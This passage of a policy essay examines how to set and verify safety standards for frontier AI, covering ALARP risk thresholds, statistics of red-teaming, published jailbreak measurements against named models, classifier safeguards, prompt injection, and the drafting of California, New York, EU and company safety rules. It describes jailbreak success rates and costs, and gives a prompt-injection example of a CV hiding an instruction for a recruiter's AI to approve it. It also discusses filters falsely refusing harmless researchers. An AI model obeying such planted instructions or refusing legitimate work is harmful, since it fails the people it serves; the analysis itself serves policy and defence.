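In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, the UK government took a more cautious approach. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, to consult by the summer and to settle any changes by the end of 2026, without reducing protection for workers or the public. It also planned an expert panel on what counts as tolerable risk in the nuclear industry. It agreed that the target of 0.02 millisieverts was too cautious, but kept the legal dose limits, the three bands and the assumption behind the target. HSE (2025) had already begun reviewing its ALARP guidelines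 for inspectors, and said it did not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

The United States has applied a similar rule to radiation, called ALARA, or "as low as reasonably achievable". In May 2025 President Trump called the rule flawed in Executive Order 14300 and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider it and to consider fixed limits instead. In January 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed his department to drop ALARA.

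The argument against ALARA is that nobody has clearly shown harm from very small doses, so companies may be spending money to remove a risk that doesn't exist. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, admits that the effects of low doses are uncertain, but this uncertainty does not show that the doses are harmless. The British government, which was also keen to build reactors, called the standard assumption the best tool available. As a compromise, a regulator can keep ALARA but insist that companies count the costs properly, which would rule out a filter worth a penny per person.

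### Applying ALARP to frontier AI

Researchers have suggested using ALARP for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how it would work with two limits. A company could not release a model whose risk was above the upper limit. Between the two limits, it would have to keep adding safeguards until the burden of the next one was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Below the lower limit, it could release the model without doing more.

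Koessler and colleagues did not think companies were ready to rely on such limits. A company can work out the benefit of a safeguard only if it can estimate the harm with and without it. Engineers at a chemical plant know roughly how often valves fail, but in 2024 there were few AI incidents to learn from. Companies knew their own models, but governments knew more about possible attackers. Companies also had a reason to produce low estimates. So Koessler and colleagues advised them to base decisions mainly on what a model can do, which is easier to test.

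One of their remedies was to have separate experts each estimate how much a model helps with one stage of a biological attack, such as getting hold of a pathogen or releasing it. That makes it harder for anyone to steer the result, but it doesn't make the result precise. If five estimates are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, and the company multiplies them, the answer is wrong by a factor of 243.

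They also saw a problem with measuring only the risk that a company's model adds to the risk from its competitors' models. Each company could then excuse its own recklessness by pointing to everyone else's.

The other obstacle is the severity of the worst outcome. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They think ALARP eases this difficulty because a developer could decide that further precautions were grossly disproportionate and release the model anyway.

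That does not seem to help. To call a precaution's cost disproportionate, the developer has to compare it with the harm the precaution would prevent. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate, and the developer would have to adopt every precaution that did any good at all. ALARP would then be very close to a zero-risk standard.

Putting a finite value on the catastrophe removes the infinity but leaves most of the problem. At HSE's figure for a fatal injury, the deaths of eight billion people come to about £18,000 trillion. A safeguard that lowered the chance of this by one in a million would be worth about £18 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, a company might have to spend up to £181 billion on it, or up to £181 million if it lowered the chance by only one in a billion. Nobody knows how to tell a one-in-a-million improvement from a one-in-a-billion one, so the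 calculation could justify almost any amount of spending. HSE did not design its figure for this purpose, and the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

The bands would also apply before any question of cost. A disaster that killed everyone would put each person at the same risk, so a model with a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 of causing one would break the British guideline for members of the public, and no cost calculation could justify it. Regulators usually want much lower odds when many people could die at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

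For lesser harms, such as help with ordinary cybercrime, the calculation is easier, but the British rules on what counts as a cost would need to change. The checklist counts only the company's own costs, while much of the burden of a strict filter falls on other people, such as a vaccine researcher whose harmless question gets no answer. That refusal would count only if it lost the company money. An AI regulator that copied this rule would push companies towards blocking too much.

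Companies that follow good practice can normally skip these calculations, but Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI has no established industry standards like those that carmakers and nuclear operators use. They want developers to build the safety argument throughout a model's development, not just by testing the finished product. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and test flights are only part of the evidence. For a model that might help with weapons, a developer would record what it did about dangerous training data, what refusal training added, what risk remained, and why the developer accepted it.

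In Britain, an inspector could reject the company's acceptance of a risk, and a court could make the company prove that it was right. If an AI company described its risks as ALARP without an inspector or a burden of proof, it would be deciding for itself whether they were low enough, much as food companies do when they declare an ingredient "generally recognized as safe".

For severe hazards that nobody can quantify, HSE already gives more weight to how bad the outcome could be than to how likely it is, and cites genetically modified organisms as an example. It also prefers to remove a hazard at the source before relying on barriers around it. In 2001 it said it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because the design itself could become dangerous when the cooling water turned to steam.

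## What testing can show about whether a safeguard holds

An inspector enforcing any safety standard for AI would need a way to tell strong safeguards from weak ones. Developers mostly rely on red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to break the safeguard. A successful attack reveals a flaw, but if every attack fails, the safeguard may be strong, or the testers may have stopped too early or tried the wrong things.

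### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers try to break a safeguard n times and fail every time. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 failed attempts and no successes, testers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in a thousand would succeed. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million would succeed takes about three million failed attempts in a row, and no number of failed attempts can show that the chance is zero.

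An attack that rarely succeeds in testing can still get past a safeguard, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a thousand, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through.

| Failed attempts by testers | Highest success rate they cannot rule out | Chance that an attacker gets through in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
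|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |

In the second row, the testers make three times as many attempts as the attacker and never get in, yet they can't rule out a better-than-even chance that the attacker will.

Aviation regulators wanted the most critical flight software to fail less than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not confirm such a low rate. One copy of the software would take about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours, and a thousand copies running at once would still take more than a century. Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write versions of the same program, assuming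 that the versions would fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments could not confirm that assumption either at such low failure rates. A developer who multiplies together the failure rates of several AI safeguards also assumes that they fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Both papers argue that testing alone cannot confirm that software is extremely reliable, though neither shows that such software is impossible. Any further confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how engineers designed the program.

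### Attackers who learn

Flight software fails by accident, but people attacking an AI safeguard learn from each refusal, so their attempts are not independent.

Suppose an attacker starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through on each attempt, but learns enough to double that chance after every 100 failures. The attacker has about a 96% chance of getting through within 500 attempts, compared with 39% for someone who learned nothing.

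*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much skill matters in choosing attacks. The researchers, working for the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which an attacker could combine in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers tried these on four models, with harmful requests about chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, explosive and cyber attacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of these areas.

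Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the expert's 500 (77%). Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% for the random combinations and 46% for the expert's. Measuring only the random attacks would have underestimated the expert's success rate by a factor of 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini.

None of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that these two models are much harder to break than the other two. But by the 3/n rule, 1,000 failures in random tests cannot rule out a success rate of 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working combinations in a pool of 100 million. The expert's 500 failures make that many unlikely, though how unlikely depends on the expert's skill.

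Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adjusts an attack based on the model's replies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had announced an automated method of that kind in February 2026 and said it produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So the test that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed did not include the strongest known attacks.

Failed attempts can also be too similar to count separately. A thousand small variations on one blocked trick provide little more evidence than a single test. Timm and colleagues corrected for this among successful jailbreaks by treating ten near-copies as close to one discovery, but the problem applies equally to failed attempts. A developer who reports a million failed attempts should have to say how different they were.

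### Six measures and their gaps

Since nobody can measure "unbreakable", testers measure other things.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | How often a particular set of attacks works | Attacks outside the set, and persistence |
| Expert hours to a first universal jailbreak | How much skilled work it takes to break the safeguard | Luck, automation, and people who copy the result |
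| Usefulness of what leaks | How much a successful attack helps the attacker | How easily the next attack will succeed |
| Share of attempts detected | How likely the developer is to notice an attacker | Whether the attacker can come back |
| Time to repair | How long a reported flaw stays open | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| False refusals | What the safeguard costs honest users | Whether it stops anyone else |

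### Success rates

Published test results can seem to contradict each other. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

The two tests probably measured different things. OpenAI counted individual requests, while FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked across most of a subject. OpenAI also presented its figures as evidence that the model itself was better trained, so they may leave out the filters around it. A success rate means little unless the developer also says which attacks it used and which safeguards were on.

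An attacker who keeps trying can still get past a safeguard that blocks 91.5% of attacks. If ten different attacks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time.

Some claims about success rates are easy to verify. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer work on Astra. An outsider with the same list of jailbreaks could check this result exactly, but it doesn't show whether other attacks would work.

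Testers also have to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a jailbreak. FAR.AI used an AI grader and compared its verdicts with human judgments on 600 responses. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. In biology it missed 33%. If those misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

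FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that result is less convincing because the grader missed some successful jailbreaks. It evidently misses more for some models than for others, since the same method found ten biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The results for Claude and GPT look sounder because human reviewers read 100 responses from an earlier model in each family and found no successful jailbreaks.

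A test of jailbreaks can also miss harmful answers that a model gives without one. When the researchers asked Grok 4.5 their 36 most technical questions about nuclear and radiological weapons ten times each, without any jailbreak, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 7 of them.

Human judges also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

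### Hours and dollars

Measuring the effort needed to break a safeguard partly avoids this problem, because it accounts for attackers who learn. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. In the first, an expert used a publicly known flaw to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 10 minutes. Finding one in the second took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

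These are single searches, so luck strongly affects the times. If the chance of success in the next hour stays the same however long a search has run, one seven-hour search is consistent with a true average anywhere from about two hours to more than eleven days. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because under the same assumption, the times for two equally strong models would differ by a factor of 40 or more in fewer than one in twenty comparisons.

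UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then, but protection varied by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), contrasts the five hours needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI attributed the differences in protection mainly to how much work companies had done on their defences, which is encouraging for anyone writing a rule because companies can be required to do more.

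Official testers may have help that criminals lack. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring systems. It also switched off some enforcement so the testers could examine parts of the system separately. An outsider without this help would probably need longer. But once someone automates an attack, expert hours are no longer a good measure of the effort it takes, because the attacker mostly pays for computer time.

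FAR.AI reports effort in dollars instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, apparently by dividing the total spent on testing by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants to be sure that one jailbreak works reliably. It was $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first round of screening. All three figures describe the same model with the same flaws, so a dollar figure is only useful next to others calculated in the same way. The ranking of the four models was the same under all the settings the researchers used.

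For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI could give only a lower limit of about $14,200, based on the same 3/n reasoning. This limit depends partly on how much testing FAR.AI did. If it had run ten times as many random attacks without success, the limit would have been about ten times higher, but the models would have been no safer.

### What the attacker gains

A jailbreak can succeed and still be of little use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4's performance on graduate-level science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other, so an attacker would have got worse advice than an honest user.

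Developers can't count on jailbreaks making a model's answers less accurate. UK AISI says its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss of accuracy disappeared as models became more capable. FAR.AI's own test measured whether a model would help with harmful requests, but not whether its answers were correct. A model's willingness to help matters less if the help is wrong or a beginner could not follow it.

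The draft severity scale from Anthropic and its partners is meant to measure how useful a jailbreak is to attackers. Assessors add up the jailbreak's scores on four criteria to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated 0, whatever its other scores.

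Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. So a developer's severity figures can improve while its safeguard is as easy to break as before, because other tools can now find the same flaws. The figures make sense as a measure of danger, but a regulator should not read them as a measure of robustness.

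In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If "critical" means level 4 on the draft scale, this does not rule out jailbreaks at level 3, which the scale calls "high".

### Detection and repair

An attacker who has to make many attempts gives the developer many chances to notice. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If the account could not be closed, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts.

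This protection depends on how well the developer can keep people out. An attacker who can open ten accounts, one after another, has about a 61% chance of succeeding. Cunningham et al. and Timm et al. both measured whether harmful answers got through, not whether the developer would have caught the person asking, so their results provide little evidence about this part of the defence.

Fast repair limits the damage when detection fails. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If a full 1% of attempts got through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. If so, the leak rate matters much less, but outsiders would need to see those answers to judge.

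Quickly fixing a safeguard against one technique is also weak evidence that the developer can do the same for the next. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot fix the copies on other people's computers. Users can also switch off the filters and cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests. Davies says that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

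### Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed public record of a safeguard improving concerns the filters that Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company writes rules about permitted and forbidden content, uses an AI model to generate examples of both, and trains the filters on those examples. The first version increased the computation needed to run the model by about 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

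Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first used separate filters for questions and answers. The second used one filter that checks each answer together with its question, which makes disguised answers easier to spot. In the third, a small filter checked everything and passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The fourth, which Anthropic tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced the small filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal signals. The model produces these signals anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter.

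Anthropic invited red-teamers to attack each design and offered bounties. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the relevant detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
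| Combined filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost fell much more clearly than robustness improved, because there were so few jailbreaks to compare. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none by luck. The three newer designs together let through 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so some improvement seems likely. The comparison is still rough because red-teamers' attempts aren't independent and Anthropic changed some of the questions and bounties between rounds.

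The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. They had also found none for the two-stage design, but experts outside the bounty programme did find such a jailbreak for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, but it deserves more prominence because it shows how much a failure to find jailbreaks can depend on who is testing.

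The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all users, so it can hide a safeguard that makes the model useless to one profession. It amounts to 500 refusals in every million requests, which may be tolerable if they are spread evenly. But if one request in a thousand concerned advanced biology, and all the refusals fell on those, the filter would block half of them. The rate also includes any correct refusals, although misuse is rare enough that most were probably mistakes.

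How often safeguards hinder legitimate users also depends on how much a developer chooses to block. Fable 5's broader safeguards, which triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch, probably hindered users more often than these filters did. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 and still reported fewer false refusals than Fable 5 had at launch, though more blocking than with its Opus 5 model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. Better engineering can therefore reduce both unsafe responses and false refusals. A rule based only on jailbreaks would give developers no reason to reduce false refusals.

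### Why nobody expects a perfect filter

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given a reason to expect that a related problem, prompt injection, will never go away. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system is reading for someone else. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He explains that programmers fixed the older flaw by keeping instructions and data strictly apart, so that a database never runs data as a command. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give some parts of the text more weight, but it may still follow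 an instruction that appears in the data.

This argument relies on how today's models work and is not a mathematical proof. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix the problem properly. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. The model is supposed to follow the user's instructions, so separating instructions from data would not help. David C also warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, and this warning does apply to jailbreaks.

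*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) proves a result about a simplified mathematical description of a language model. If the model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt will make that behaviour likely, and longer prompts can make it likelier. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it completely therefore leaves a way to bring it back. The proof does not show that an attacker could find the prompt in a reasonable time, and it does not cover separate filters around the model.

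*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can work, because an attacker can disguise a harmful prompt so well that the filter cannot distinguish it from a harmless one. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the filter having less computing power than the model it protects. It shows that such models can exist, not that every commercial model is one. It also covers only filters that examine text from outside the model, so it doesn't rule out a monitor that reads the model's internal signals, as Anthropic's probe does.

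These results don't rule out every kind of perfectly safe system, since a model that refuses every request is immune to jailbreaks. They cast doubt on whether a model can be both useful and impossible to jailbreak, but they don't show how often a good one will fail. A developer could accept every proof and still build a safeguard that costs more to break than any criminal would pay.

Engineers can be certain that a safeguard will hold if it restricts what a system is able to do, rather than relying on the system to resist persuasion. David C recommends ordinary software controls that do this, and says an AI system reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If an email assistant has no access to a bank account, nobody can trick it into making a payment. An engineer can confirm this by checking the assistant's permissions, without running three million trials.

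This doesn't work when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a pathogen. The nearest equivalent is to keep the knowledge out of the model. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on an attempt to do this with open-weight protein models. Removing dangerous material from the training data was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training by a user.

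## How AI laws and company policies have worded the duty to be safe

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent disasters caused with the most powerful AI models. By the end of August he had changed its central safety test twice, each time requiring developers to prove less.

### California's SB 1047, draft by draft

Under the first drafts, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" about a model only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, according to a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts retrained the model to bring it out.

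No developer had to pass the test, though it sounds close to a zero-risk standard. Passing freed a developer from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not pass could still train the model under a written safety plan and release it, unless an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use it to cause a disaster.

Developers would have made this determination before training, when there was no model to test. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a developer could have argued that its planned model would be weaker than an existing one that already had the exemption, or than a smaller one that plainly lacked dangerous abilities. An outsider could have roughly checked such a comparison. But a company building the most capable model in the world could not have used it, and that case worried the bill's supporters most.

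A later draft, which the bill-tracking site LegiPlex reproduces with the changes marked, replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". The new wording required a developer to support a claim that the model was not hazardous, which is easier than ruling out the possibility that it was. If a model failed nearly every test of weapons knowledge but gave a few odd answers nobody could explain, its developer might have met the new standard but not the old one.

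The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed dropping the exemption and requiring outside audits from 2028. Without the exemption, every developer under the bill had to provide reasonable assurance.

California's AI safety bill expressly defined "reasonable assurance" as less than full certainty, but opponents took it to mean near-certainty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out the definition and argued that misreadings, including one in a letter from Caltech, probably helped get the phrase removed. Accountants have long used the phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence, so it was not as strange as critics suggested.

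In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on the bill's campaign site, credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Anthropic had the most visible influence. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that many of the August changes followed the company's suggestions, though Wiener did not accept all of them. It is less clear who asked for the earlier change to "reasonable assurance".

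Anthropic had wanted the state to punish companies mainly for disasters they caused, and to police them less beforehand. The August amendments also limited fines for violations that harmed nobody. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then gave the bill cautious support. In a letter quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), he praised the bill for making companies adopt a safety plan "whose details are up to them" and be honest about that plan.

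Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, the care that a sensible person would take in the same position. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, concluded that no one would ever have to "prove" anything. That is a slight exaggeration, because developers still had to write a safety plan, and the bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the burden of proof had moved to the state. Thin evidence counted against a developer under "reasonable assurance", but it would usually help the developer under "reasonable care", because the state would have to show that the developer had been careless.

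Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Softening the standard of care had won over Anthropic, but that standard was not Newsom's main complaint.

### SB 53 and the duty to publish

A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Large developers have to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, decide which risks are too high, and check whether their safeguards are adequate. They must follow the framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

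To comply, a developer has to show that the documents exist and are honest, and that its staff followed the framework. An inspector can check all of this without determining whether the model is safe. This improves on voluntary policies, which a company could quietly ignore.

But each developer writes the framework that the state then holds it to. A company that promises never to release a model after testers find a universal jailbreak risks a fine if it does, while a company that promises only to "take test results into account" can hardly break its promise. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against firm commitments.

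The fines are also small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a company a large developer under the law.

### What happened to New York's ban

New York's legislature tried to keep a limit on the risk itself. In June 2025 it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which forbade developers to release a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

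Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. She wrote in a memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version she signed still required developers to put safeguards in place before releasing a model, a lawyer noted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Negotiators then removed the ban on unreasonable risk, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

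Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows California's law. Developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations.

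The final text calls for developers to address catastrophic risks that are "foreseeable" and "material". Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Cybersecurity Law Report that these words let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. He meant to reassure companies, but a developer could use the same wording to avoid assessing the risk that matters most.

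Hochul had a point about specificity, since the passed bill gave no way to tell a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one. But American pesticide law has used the phrase "unreasonable risk" for decades, and it works there because EPA studies each product and decides. New York's final law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature could have taken a similar approach by keeping the ban and telling this office to define unreasonable risk, but it deleted the ban.

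### Anthropic's promise about expert testers

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to release a sufficiently dangerous type of model if it showed "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk" when world-class experts attacked it in tests. The company stressed that this went further than a promise to run the tests.

The rule was strict, but Anthropic could obey it because the company decides what it releases. Outsiders would have found it harder to check, because the company did not define "meaningful" and chose the experts itself. Read literally, the promise might also have blocked every such release, since the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

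The promise never decided a release because Anthropic replaced it in October 2024, before the company had treated any model as dangerous enough for the rule to apply. The first such model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Under the 2024 wording, red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently get help that would greatly increase their ability to do harm, compared with other available tools.

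A single impressive jailbreak could have stopped a release under the 2023 wording, but the 2024 wording let Anthropic go ahead if the jailbreak was unreliable, needed unusual resources, or gave attackers little they could not find elsewhere. The newer promise was weaker but in some ways better, because it specified what testers should measure. It gave no figures, though, so Anthropic still decided what counted as "highly unlikely".

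The 2023 policy also contained a promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a commitment to stop training at a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that its AI would be safe. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic said it would pause if its progress outstripped its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". This is milder, because a company can follow every necessary procedure and still be unsure that its model is safe.

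Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, and outside review of some of those reports. It covers how to choose the reviewers, what access they get, and what their review should contain. It also recommends safety measures for the whole industry, separately from what Anthropic says it will do alone. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

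An Anthropic executive said "unilateral commitments" made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. If the most careful company stops, less careful ones may take its customers and influence, and the public may be no safer. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions easier for outsiders to follow.

Critics reply that a promise to pause is supposed to hold up under competition, since a company hardly needs one when pausing has no downside. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, thought the change was understandable but told TIME that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that alerted people to it.

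Anthropic's old promise was already weaker than it looked, because since 2024 the company had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its policy in April 2025. It had earlier said that it would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, but the new policy allowed it to release more dangerous models if their safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm.

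California's law, which gave companies a reason to avoid firm promises, took effect eight weeks before Anthropic's revision. There is no sign that the law caused the revision, and Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with the law. Still, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators required developers to have such policies but not to keep the strict parts.

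### Europe's "acceptable" risk

The European Union's AI Act limits risk in general terms. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, the European Commission proposed in 2021 that developers eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Any remaining risk had to be "acceptable".

Legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino examined that draft in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) and thought "as far as possible" was unworkable, especially if courts read it narrowly. Suppose a developer could cut a recruitment tool's error rate from 2% to 1.9% by tripling its running cost. That reduction is possible, so the developer would have to make it and then look for the next one, since the phrase doesn't specify when to stop.

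Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that no measurement can settle whether a risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on what people value. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits. Under that approach, a developer would consider how likely and serious the harm was, what it would cost to prevent, and what good the system did, much as judges do in negligence cases. They also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say, so that the company selling a recruitment tool, for example, would not be the one to decide how much unfairness job applicants should put up with.

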